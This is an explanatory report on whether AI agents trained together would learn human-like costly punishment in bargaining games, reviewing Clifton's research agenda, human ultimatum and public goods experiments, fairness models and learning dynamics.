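# Do AI agents trained together bargain like people? Fairness, costly punishment and what game theory can predict

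## What exactly is being asked, and in which games?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. The responder either accepts, and the split goes through, or rejects, and both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should therefore accept any positive amount. But *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) draws on experiments in which about half of responders reject offers below 20 per cent of the sum, and proposers tend to offer 40 to 50 per cent. Rejecting a low offer is a case of costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower the payoff of someone who seems to have acted badly.

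Many AI systems now learn partly by interacting with other AI systems, and the rules of the ultimatum game don't require human players. The question here is whether such systems would come to refuse bad offers, as people sometimes do, even when refusing leaves them worse off.

### Clifton's question

The question in this form comes from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center studies how very capable AI systems might avoid destructive conflict with one another. Clifton asked whether multi-agent training, in which several learning agents shape one another's experience, will "result in human-like bargaining behaviors", and gave the example of paying to punish those who appear to act unfairly.

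He attached two further questions, one of which is about prediction. Classical game theory predicts behaviour by finding an equilibrium among players who maximise their own stated payoffs without error. Behavioural game theory fits models to how people have actually played, adding social preferences, mistakes, limited reasoning or learning. An analyst can work out much of the trained agents' conduct on paper if they act like the idealised players, but needs the behavioural models if they act like people. A third possibility, easy to miss in Clifton's wording, is that the agents might depart from equilibrium in ways that no human does. Models that include learning and error might then still help, but the parameter values fitted to human subjects would not.

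The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates two disputes: whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes, and whether the theory can predict behaviour. Clifton's question belongs to the second. Someone who has to deal with an agent would like to know in advance whether it will refuse a low offer, regardless of whether refusing is a mistake.

Clifton's other follow-up question, which he marked as critical, is whether agents with such habits could still bargain peacefully. A peaceful bargaining strategy, in his sense, is a set of strategies that avoids destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to a set that leads to it. He was not confident that AI systems would use such strategies by default, partly because training methods resembling evolution might produce human-like rules of thumb instead of rational bargaining.

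Rejecting an unfair split in the ultimatum game is equivalent, as Clifton pointed out, to carrying out a threat after the target has refused to give in, when doing so leaves the threatener worse off. A purely self-interested threatener would let the matter drop, and a target who knows this can ignore the threat. If an agent had the human habit of rejecting unfair splits, others would have to take its threats seriously, and some of those threats would end in real losses for both sides.

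The habit is not necessarily all bad. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), including Clifton, warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competitive multi-agent training might select for vengefulness, much as evolution plausibly did in humans. They acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation in many settings depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they consider vengefulness a crude way to do this and argue that punishment calibrated to avoid needless waste would work better.

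### A four-unit ultimatum game

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) introduces a very small version of the ultimatum game that shows where the theory's prediction comes from. The proposer has 4 units to divide and offers the responder either 2 or 1. The responder always accepts an offer of 2, so she only decides whether to accept an offer of 1.

| Proposer offers | Responder's plan for an offer of 1 | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
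|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | accept | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | reject | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | accept | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | reject | 0 | 0 |

The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* describes backward induction as the proposer working out what will happen in the final stage and then reasoning back to the first. In the final stage here, the responder faces an offer of 1. She gets 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects, so she accepts. Knowing this, the proposer offers 1, because that earns the proposer 3, while offering 2 earns only 2. The pair "offer 1, accept 1" is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

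It is not the only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, and "offer 2, reject 1" also meets that condition. If the responder plans to reject 1, the proposer gets 2 by offering 2 and nothing by offering 1, so he has no reason to change. If the proposer offers 2, the responder gets 2 whatever she plans to do with lower offers, so she has no reason to change either. This equilibrium depends on her threat to reject 1, but if she were actually offered 1, carrying out the threat would leave her with 0 instead of 1. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on such empty threats.

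The threat can work even if the responder sometimes accepts a low offer. If the responder accepts a low offer with probability *y*, offering 1 earns the proposer 3*y* on average, while offering 2 earns 2 for sure. Offering 2 is therefore a best reply whenever *y* is at most 2/3, meaning that the responder rejects at least one low offer in three.

Larger versions of the game have the same structure but more equilibria. Gale and colleagues also studied a pie of 40 units, in which the proposer offers a whole number from 1 to 40 and the responder sets the smallest offer she will accept. Any offer that equals the responder's minimum gives a Nash equilibrium, so there are forty. Only one of them is subgame perfect, the one in which the responder gets a single unit. The famous prediction that the responder will accept almost nothing therefore depends on ruling out empty threats. Self-interest and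 Nash equilibrium alone would allow almost any split. Whether a learning process rules out empty threats is a separate question from whether a careful reasoner would.

In the equilibrium "offer 2, reject 1", nobody rejects anything because nobody makes low offers. A group of trained agents could therefore play without a single rejection and still contain responders who would refuse every offer of 1. To find out, an experimenter has to offer them 1.

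### The other two games

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each player holds some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays a fixed amount to every player, less than one token each but more than one token in total. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to everyone. Each player ends with 32 if all contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. Whatever the others do, a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token instead of contributing it.

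Some experiments add a punishment stage, in which players see the contributions and can spend tokens to take tokens away from others, say 1 to remove 3. Spending 4 tokens then takes the free-rider from 44 to 32, which cancels the gain from free-riding. Backward induction applies as it does in the ultimatum game. If the game ends after the punishment stage, no self-interested player spends anything on punishment, so the prospect of it deters nobody and nobody contributes. Each contributor would in any case prefer that another contributor did the punishing.

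In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Clifton used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

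Players can have reason to cooperate when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *δ*. The expected number of further rounds is then *δ*/(1 − *δ*), or nine when *δ* is 0.9. A player might use "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, or the milder "tit-for-tat", which copies the other player's last move. Against grim trigger, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good once *δ* reaches one half. The threat behind grim trigger is credible because once both players expect defection, defecting is the best reply. But if both know which round is the last, backward induction rules out cooperation. Nothing deters defection in the last round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

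### Agents that learn from reward

In most of the experiments, the agents start without any theory of the game and learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. Its policy is the rule that takes what it observes and returns an action, or a probability for each action. In the four-unit game, the proposer's whole policy is one number, the probability of offering 2, and the responder's is the probability *y* of accepting 1. Each agent's reward is normally the number of units it takes home.

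Two ways of training several agents at once come up repeatedly. Under independent learning, which papers on language models call naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Under self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so in the ultimatum game it learns both to make offers to these copies and to answer theirs. Hammond and colleagues say self-play played a critical part in superhuman systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. Unlike in Go, however, both sides can lose in a bargaining game.

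The choice of reward can determine the result before training begins. If an agent is scored on the units it receives, accepting an offer of 1 is better than rejecting it and getting 0. If training instead selects agents by how they do relative to their opponents, rejecting is better, because accepting leaves the responder 2 units behind the proposer and rejecting leaves them level. Hammond and colleagues list selection on relative performance as one way competitive training could favour conflict-prone traits. An agent selected this way would refuse low offers even if it had no notion of fairness.

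The Nash bargaining solution is also a useful yardstick for fair splits. It is the split that maximises (*V*₁ − *d*₁)(*V*₂ − *d*₂), the product of both players' gains over having no deal, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are what the players get from an agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without one. In the four-unit game both get 0 without a deal, so an even split scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the lopsided one 3 × 1 = 3. The solution need not be even. If the 4 units were finely divisible and the first player got 1 without a deal while the other still got 0, the solution would give the first player 2.5 and the other 1.5.

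John Nash derived the formula in 1950 from four conditions. The agreement should waste nothing, treat players in identical positions identically, not depend on the scale used to measure each side's utility, and stay the same when options nobody would have chosen are removed. Clifton also notes that the same split emerges as a subgame perfect equilibrium when two very patient players alternate offers. Classical theory predicts a lopsided result in the ultimatum game because only one side makes an offer, but it can predict an even result when both do. An even split between trained agents therefore does not by itself show that they bargain like people.

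### Punishing for gain, punishing at a loss, and walking away

*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), by Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, studies an ultimatum game in which the proposer meets the same responder repeatedly. The responder can then reject low offers early on in the hope of better ones later. In the four-unit game, each refusal of an offer of 1 costs the responder 1 unit, but if it moves the proposer to offer 2 from then on, the responder gains 1 extra unit per round. With *δ* at 0.9, a responder could refuse six low offers in a row and still gain overall, provided that the proposer then always offered 2. This is strategic punishment, which benefits the punisher later by changing how others treat them.

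Non-strategic punishment is punishment that cannot benefit the punisher, now or later. The standard case is rejecting an offer in a one-time, anonymous encounter between strangers. Without anonymity, outsiders could hear about the rejection, and the punisher could gain a useful reputation. Gale and colleagues observe that people seldom play take-it-or-leave-it games under total anonymity in ordinary life, so rejecting a positive offer may maintain a reputation for toughness. They think people can carry this norm into the laboratory, where it no longer makes sense.

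Whether non-strategic punishment counts as irrational depends on what the payoffs include. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of language models' judgements and choices, follows the behavioural literature in treating a responder's refusal as inconsistent with narrow value maximisation but rational once her utility includes fairness or self-respect. This broader view of utility helps describe people, but it needs more justification for a trained agent, because the designers specified the reward. If that reward is the units the agent takes home, a lasting taste for fairness would be something that training had added.

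Both kinds of punishment immediately lower the punisher's own payoff, whereas ceasing to cooperate raises it in the short run. Rejecting the offer of 1 forfeits that 1, and destroying three of another player's tokens uses up one of the punisher's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner is going to defect gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating, so defecting is better in that round. A public goods player who stops contributing in disgust gains 0.6 for each token withheld. Both players may still lose the benefits of cooperation over a longer run. Experiments in which agents learn tit-for-tat are therefore weak evidence that agents learn costly punishment.

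### What would count as human-like

"Human-like" is vague enough that almost any refusal could qualify, so it helps to fix four tests.

The simplest measure is how often the agent rejects low offers, and how that rate changes with the size of the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* provides a workable procedure, which is to fix a sum, present every whole-dollar offer below half of it, and record the rejection rate. A high rate alone doesn't show that the agent rejects offers because they are low, since an agent that has barely learned anything will reject offers at random, including generous ones.

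Another question is whether agents still reject low offers in a single anonymous encounter, where rejecting cannot benefit them. This is hard to test during training, because a run may consist of a million separate one-round games against the same partner, and refusals in early games can change what that partner offers in later ones. The run as a whole is then a repeated game, even though each game is nominally one-shot. A cleaner test is to stop all learning, pair the agent with a stranger, and see whether it still turns down an offer of 1. If it does, the refusal is non-strategic in that encounter, whatever benefit first produced the habit.

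People also punish motives, so another test is whether an agent's rejections depend on the proposer's intentions. Suppose the proposer could only have offered 1 or 0, or a coin toss had chosen the offer. The responder faces the same 3–1 split as before, but the proposer has not been mean. An agent that rejects the split just as often is responding only to the amounts. To pass, an agent must be able to observe what the proposer could have done instead, which may not be possible in a simple experiment.

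The last test is whether uninvolved third parties punish. A bystander that has lost nothing sees a proposer keep 3 of the 4 units and can spend some of its own units to reduce the proposer's. The bystander has no low offer to refuse, and if it is anonymous and will not meet the proposer again, it cannot expect punishment to bring it better treatment later.

An agent could pass all four and still not answer Clifton's question, because he asked what multi-agent training produces. Hammond and colleagues list competition among agents during training and imitation of human data as separate sources of traits such as vengefulness. A language model that has read many accounts of people refusing insulting offers may refuse them too, before it has ever played against another model. For such systems, the informative comparison is between the same model before and after training with others. Agents that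 begin with no human data avoid this problem, and researchers still work with them. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) uses simple reward learners in the ultimatum game, but it gives them a fairness objective alongside their own payoff, which builds in part of what Clifton wanted to see emerge.

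## How do people bargain, and when do they pay to punish unfairness?

In September 1977 Werner Güth, a new economics professor in Cologne, received 1,000 German marks to run experiments. In many earlier bargaining studies, people had negotiated face to face, so they might have agreed on a fair split only because they liked each other. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that he wanted to reduce such influences and started with the simplest case, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

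*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the results for 21 pairs who divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, according to Falk's lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*, and seven of them offered half. Responders refused two offers, one of them 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered half. These offers were slightly closer to the classical prediction, but responders did not move towards it and refused five offers.

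Later experiments gave similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent and an average rejection rate of 16 per cent. The rejection rate covers all offers, most of which are close to half, so it is not the rate at which people refuse unfair offers. Of the 875 offers in nine samples that Falk tabulates, 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth.

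That leaves only about 33 very low offers, so the rejection rate for them is less certain than you might expect from such a famous result. Güth and Kocher write that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent, which would mean more rejections than the rate of about one half given earlier.

Experimenters can get around the shortage by asking responders in advance which offers they would refuse, then applying those answers to the actual offer. Economists call this the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used it. A trained agent's policy contains a reply to every offer, so strategy-method data are probably the closer human comparison. If an agent is compared with people in ordinary one-offer experiments, the difference in method alone should produce a gap of about that size.

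Proposers' offers are weaker evidence of fairness than responders' refusals, because a selfish proposer who fears a refusal will also offer a lot. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse. When people play it for real money, the most common offer is zero, although some still give half. Falk also describes Bolton and Zwick's "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the offer that classical theory predicts.

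### How far societies differ

Most of this evidence comes from students. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran the game with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities in Colombia and wage workers in Accra. The stake was one day's local wage. Players were anonymous and were paired only once, and responders said in advance which offers they would refuse, in steps of 10 per cent of the stake.

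In every population, responders refused more often as the offer fell from half the stake towards nothing, but refusal rates varied widely. Overall, 56.5 per cent of responders refused an offer of a tenth of the stake. Fewer than 15 per cent refused it in five societies (the Tsimane, the Shuar, the Samburu, Isanga village and Yasawa), while more than 60 per cent refused it in four other populations.

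Henrich and colleagues also calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most money, given how often local responders refused. The best offer was 50 per cent of the stake in two populations and 10 per cent, the smallest positive offer the rules allowed, in eight. So in about half of these populations, a proposer who followed backward induction would have done as well as possible.

Measured personal characteristics explain little of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept. The population people belonged to accounted for about 34 per cent of it, and adding sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised that only to about 42 per cent. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world, but national survey scores for individualism, trust or deference to authority did not predict that behaviour.

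Some people also refuse offers that are too generous. In six of the 14 non-student populations, refusals rose again as offers increased from half the stake to all of it, and in two of those six, about half the responders or more refused an offer of the whole stake. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation. Typical student samples do not show this pattern, so a definition of "human-like" based on students would leave it out.

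The same researchers also tested whether bystanders would pay to punish unfairness. In this game, scaled to a stake of $100, the first player decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. A third player holds $50 and can pay $10 to take $30 from the first. About two-thirds of the third players were willing to pay when the first player passed nothing. That share again varied widely, from around 28 per cent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to over 90 per cent among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished more in this game also tended to give more in the dictator game, as some models of cultural evolution predict.

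Children appear to develop the willingness to punish on behalf of others as they grow up. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, in which researchers found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and in how social norms influence it.

A game among strangers may be a poor guide to how people treat their neighbours. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded ethnographic texts from 60 largely non-industrial societies. They estimate that third parties punished offenders in about 94 per cent of the societies, and that victims did so in about 67 per cent. However, they count any action that makes an offender worse off, including action by institutions, and they don't require the punisher to give anything up. A chief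 who fines a thief, for example, may well gain from it. The texts are therefore good evidence that third parties punish offenders, but much weaker evidence that they sacrifice anything to do so.

### Punishing free-riders, and punishing contributors

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, used the public goods game from the previous section, with the same numbers and punishment stage. They had 240 students play six rounds with punishment and six without, and changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If a punished free-rider contributed more afterwards, the benefit therefore went to other players and not to the punisher.

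Still, 84 per cent of subjects punished at least once in the rounds that allowed it, and in about three-quarters of cases an above-average contributor was punishing a below-average one. Punishment raised contributions substantially. In the last round with punishment, over three-quarters of subjects contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, while in the last round without it more than half contributed nothing.

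*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) suggests that punishment is a less reliable remedy for free-riding than this result implied. In the study, 1,120 students in 16 cities played a similar game in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Subjects punished free-riders in every city, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was common in Athens and Muscat and rare in Boston and Melbourne. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

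Some people may have punished high contributors in revenge, because they suspected those contributors of having punished them. Whatever the cause, a group of agents that punished cooperators and destroyed much of its own income would still fall within the range of human behaviour.

### Stakes, entitlement and experience

People reject fewer offers when rejection costs them more, but the effect is small over ordinary sums. Falk notes that in an American experiment with $100 to divide, some responders still turned down as much as $30. In regressions by Oosterbeek and colleagues, increasing the sum by 48 per cent reduced rejections about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point.

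In high-stakes experiments, as in others, few proposers made low offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) therefore worded the instructions to encourage them. They worked in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest of which was worth many months' wages. As the sum increased, responders rejected the same proportional offer less often, and at the largest sum they rejected almost none, even when their share was low.

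How the players got their roles also affects which shares they find insulting. In most experiments the money is a windfall and neither player has a better claim to it. Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles instead, and the proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's. According to Güth and Kocher, hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders got around a third.

Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from experiments in which people played many rounds. With experience, responders accepted offers above about a fifth of the sum more often and lower offers less often, so practice did not teach them to accept whatever they could get. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no overall effect of experience on rejection rates, perhaps because the two changes roughly cancel out.

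### Inequity aversion

Economists have mostly tried to explain these refusals by changing what players want, while still assuming that they choose well. (Models with errors or limited reasoning are an alternative.) The best-known attempt is by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assume inequity aversion, which means that being worse off or better off than another player lowers one's utility. If a player gets *x* and the other gets *y*, the player's utility is

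*U* = *x* − *a* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The weight *a* measures how much the player minds being behind, and *b* how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *a*. With *n* players, the model adds up the gaps between her and each of the others, and divides each weight by *n* − 1.

The lowest acceptable offer follows directly. Let the sum be 1 and the offer be a share *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s*, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, and she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If she refuses, both get nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when *s*(1 + 2*a*) ≥ *a*, which gives

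*s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

She accepts any offer if *a* = 0, needs at least 25 per cent if *a* = 0.5, and needs at least 33 per cent if *a* = 1. The threshold stays below one half however large *a* becomes.

To match the ultimatum data, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that 30 per cent of people have *a* = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1, and 10 per cent have 4, which makes them refuse any offer below 44 per cent. With these values, 70 per cent of responders refuse an offer of 20 per cent, 40 per cent refuse an offer of 30 per cent, and 10 per cent refuse an offer of 40 per cent. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which nine in ten responders accept. He earns 60 per cent of the total on average, compared with 56 per cent if he offers the 44 per cent that everyone accepts. A proposer with *b* above one half offers an even split, because each unit he gives away closes the gap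 by two. Fehr and Schmidt put 40 per cent of people in that group.

The model also explains why fairness can disappear in a market. Falk describes an experiment by Prasnikar and Roth in which nine proposers competed to share $10 with one responder. Offers averaged $8.90 from the beginning and soon reached almost the full $10. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by bidding less, because someone else will outbid him. He therefore bids as a selfish person would.

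It implies that inequity-averse people in a group would punish a free-rider only if they expected others to do the same. Suppose a contributor has 24 tokens, the free-rider has 44 and two other contributors have 24 each. If she alone spends 1 token on punishment, the gap to the free-rider shrinks by 2, but she falls 1 behind each of the other contributors. Her total disadvantage stays the same and she is a token poorer, so she doesn't punish. If the other two each spend a token, joining them is worthwhile when *a* + *b* is greater than 1.5.

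Several of the findings above don't fit the model. The threshold *a*/(1 + 2*a*) is a share of the sum, whatever its size, so refusals in the Indian villages should not have declined as the sum grew. Since *b* is less than 1, a responder should never refuse more than half. Nor should anyone punish a higher contributor, because the punisher is already ahead and would be paying to widen the gap. A bystander should pay $10 to punish a player who passed nothing only if *a* + *b*/2 is greater than 1. On Fehr and Schmidt's numbers that holds for about 40 per cent of people, but Henrich and colleagues observed two-thirds punishing. One could choose different weights for each population, but the model would then describe behaviour more than predict it.

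### Intentions

The model also leaves out motives. In *When social outcomes aren't fair*, Blount (1995) asked responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Their average minimum was $2.91 when a self-interested person made the offer, $2.08 when a person with no stake made it, and $1.20 when a random device did. A given offer left the same gap between the players' payoffs in each case, so inequity aversion would predict the same minimum in all three.

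In *On the Nature of Fair Intentions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran four small games with 10 units in which the proposer could always offer 2 and keep 8, but the other option varied. When that option was an even split, 44 per cent of responders refused the 2 units, but only 9 per cent refused when it was to offer nothing.

Rabin (1993) had already proposed a theory in which this matters, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. People in his model want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. To measure a player's kindness, take the payoff he gives the other player and subtract a reference payoff, which is the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given her without waste. Then divide by the difference between the most and the least he could have given her at all. A player's utility is

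*U* = *x* + *k′*(1 + *k*),

where *x* is her material payoff, *k* is her kindness to the other player, and *k′* is how kind she believes he is being to her. If *k′* is negative, she gains by making *k* lower.

Suppose the proposer expects the responder to accept. If he offers 2 when he could have offered 5, the midpoint is 3.5 and his kindness is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −0.5. If his only alternative was to offer 0, the midpoint is 1 and his kindness is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. If he had no alternative, Rabin sets his kindness to zero.

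| Alternative to offering 2 of 10 units | Responders who refused 2 | Proposer's kindness in Rabin's model |
|---|---|---|
| offer 5 | 44% | −0.5 |
| offer 8 | 27% | −0.5 |
| none | 18% | 0 |
| offer 0 | 9% | 0.5 |

Rabin's model can also account for the effect of stakes. Suppose each unit is worth *m* to the responder and the alternative is an even split. Refusing counts as fully unkind (*k* = −1) and gives her a utility of 0. Accepting counts as neutral (*k* = 0) and gives her 2*m* − 0.5. She refuses only if *m* is below 0.25, because the model limits how much kindness can affect her utility but not how much money can.

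However, intentions alone don't explain why 18 per cent of responders refuse when the proposer had no choice, or why people demand $1.20 from a random device. In the model, the first two rows of the table are equally unkind, although their refusal rates differ a good deal. The model also can't explain refusals of very generous offers, since refusing would mean hurting someone kind. It leaves out bystanders because it covers only two players reacting to how each treats the other. Revenge fits better, so the model might explain part of the punishment of high contributors.

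Güth and Kocher also point out that Rabin's model covers only normal-form games, in which players choose complete plans at the outset. Modeling a responder who revises her view of the proposer when she sees his offer requires a sequential version, which others developed later. Neither Rabin's model nor Fehr and Schmidt's includes learning, so they do not account for the changes that Cooper and Dutcher found.

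### The human standard on the four tests

Human rejection rates vary so widely that no single rate can serve as the standard for an agent. Rejecting offers of a tenth of the total 15 per cent of the time would match human behaviour in some places, while 60 per cent would match it in others. The pattern of rejections is more informative, especially whether they become less common as offers approach half and whether they depend on what else the proposer could have offered.

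| Test | What people do | Variation and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Do they refuse low offers? | Refusals rise as offers fall below half. Henrich and colleagues found that 56.5% refused a tenth of the stake. | Under 15% in five societies and over 60% in four populations. Close to zero at very high stakes. |
| Do they still refuse in a single anonymous encounter? | Yes. They also pay to punish free-riders whom they will not meet again. | Some refusals in every population, but few in several of them. Some people punish contributors too. |
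| Do the proposer's intentions matter? | Yes. 44% refused 2 of 10 units when the proposer could have offered 5, and 9% when he could only have offered 0 instead. | 18% refused even when the proposer had no choice. The evidence comes mainly from students. |
| Do uninvolved third parties punish? | About two-thirds paid to punish a player who passed nothing. | From about 28% to over 90%, depending on the society. |

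## Why would an agent that only seeks reward turn down a low offer?

Inequity aversion and Rabin's model both explain refusals by assuming that players care about more than their own payoff. An agent whose reward is just the number of units it receives has no such additional motive. It gives up units each time it refuses an offer, so training should gradually eliminate refusals.

An agent that only seeks reward might refuse a low offer for at least three reasons. Low offers may be so rare that being willing to refuse them barely reduces its total reward. Refusing may earn it more reward later. Or it may have a motive to refuse that its designers built in, that it copied from people, or that it learned in repeated games and still acts on in single games. An experimenter could see the same refusal rate in all three cases, but it would take a different change in each to stop the refusals.

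### When low offers are too rare to teach anything

Suppose large populations of proposers and responders play the four-unit game, meeting at random for single games. Let *x* be the share of proposers who offer 1, and *y* the share of responders who accept 1. Suppose also that a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average in its population, a rule biologists call the replicator dynamics. Gale and colleagues show that a simple model of individual learning leads to the same equations.

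As before, offering 1 earns 3*y* on average, against 2 for offering 2. Accepting 1 beats refusing it by one unit, but a responder only faces that choice in a share *x* of her games. This gives

*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*y* − 2)

*y*′ = *xy*(1 − *y*).

The share of responders who accept low offers never falls, because accepting always earns at least as much reward as refusing. But it grows in proportion to *x*, the share of proposers who make low offers, so if proposers give up low offers quickly enough, responders stop learning to accept them.

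To find out where play ends, divide the first equation by the second, which removes time, and collect the terms in *x* on one side:

d*x*/(1 − *x*) = (3*y* − 2)/(*y*(1 − *y*)) d*y*.

Integrating both sides shows that *y*²(1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*) stays constant during play. If low offers die out, *x* is 0 and this quantity is *y*²(1 − *y*), which is at most 4/27, reached at *y* = 2/3. Play that starts with a higher value can't end in fair offers. When half of all offers are low at the start, the value is 2*y*²(1 − *y*), which reaches 4/27 at *y* = 1/3. Play therefore ends in fair offers if *y* starts below 1/3, and in the subgame perfect outcome if it starts above.

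| Responders who accept 1 at the start | What happens to low offers, starting from 50% | Responders who accept 1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | die out | 30% |
| 30% | die out | 50% |
| 40% | fall to 23%, then take over | all |
| 50% | fall to 41%, then take over | all |

In the second row, every proposer ends up offering 2, and half of the responders would still refuse an offer of 1. These responders have no reason to refuse, but they didn't learn to accept because proposers stopped making the offers they would have learned from.

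Whether fair offers survive depends heavily on where the agents start. If 10 per cent of offers are low at first, fair offers survive as long as fewer than about 54 per cent of responders initially accept low ones. If 90 per cent are low, the limit is about 13 per cent. Agents that first choose at random start at *x* = *y* = 0.5, so in this game they should end up at the subgame perfect outcome.

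### Adding noise

Real learners make mistakes and try things out, so a few low offers keep coming. Gale and colleagues found that whether these offers teach every responder to accept depends on which side's behavior is noisier, the proposers' or the responders'.

Suppose that noise continually pulls a small share *d*ₚ of proposers and a small share *d*ᵣ of responders towards choosing at random. When low offers are rare, noise adds them at a rate of about *d*ₚ/2 and proposers abandon them at a rate of *x*(2 − 3*y*), so *x* settles near *d*ₚ/(2(2 − 3*y*)). On the other side, the cost of refusing pushes *y* up by *xy*(1 − *y*), while noise pulls it back towards one half by *d*ᵣ(*y* − ½). These forces balance when

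*d*ᵣ/*d*ₚ = *y*(1 − *y*)/((2 − 3*y*)(2*y* − 1)).

When noise is small, fair offers can last only if responders are more than about 5.8 (exactly 3 + 2√2) times as noisy as proposers. At ten times, *y* settles near 0.53, below the 2/3 at which low offers start to earn proposers more than fair ones. If both sides are equally noisy, responders get enough low offers to learn to accept them, and fair offers don't last.

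Gale and colleagues argue that responders are noisier than proposers because players take less care when they have less at stake. If nearly all offers are fair, a responder loses almost nothing by having the wrong plan for a low one, whereas a proposer who misjudges what responders will accept can lose a lot. They tried 16 versions of their 40-unit game in which noise fell as the stakes rose, and offers settled at 9 units in all of them.

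When noise is fixed, offers above the minimum also survive more easily in the 40-unit game than in the four-unit game. With every strategy equally common at the start and equal noise on both sides, offers settled at 7 units. They fell to 1 when responders were a hundred times less noisy than proposers. So agents that start at random may settle on different offers depending on how finely they can divide the sum. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* warns against applying conclusions from the small game directly to the large one. It identifies a separate small game inside the full game for each equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect.

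Gale and colleagues caution readers against focusing on their figure of just over 20 per cent, since other kinds of noise give other numbers. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 units instead of 3, it would be worth making even if half of responders refused, and play would go to the subgame perfect outcome whatever the relative noise.

Their argument also holds only if agents learn gradually. A responder who switched completely to the better reply at the slightest difference in payoff would stop refusing low offers at once. Many reinforcement learners adjust gradually, so the argument could apply to them. But if an experimenter gives both agents the same exploration rate, a natural default, the condition for fair offers to last in the four-unit game is not met.

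### Simulated learners and human data

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) tested a learning explanation of this kind against human play. Each simulated player keeps a number for each strategy, called its propensity, and chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to its propensity. After every game, the player adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it used. The players know nothing about their opponents' payoffs and have no views about fairness.

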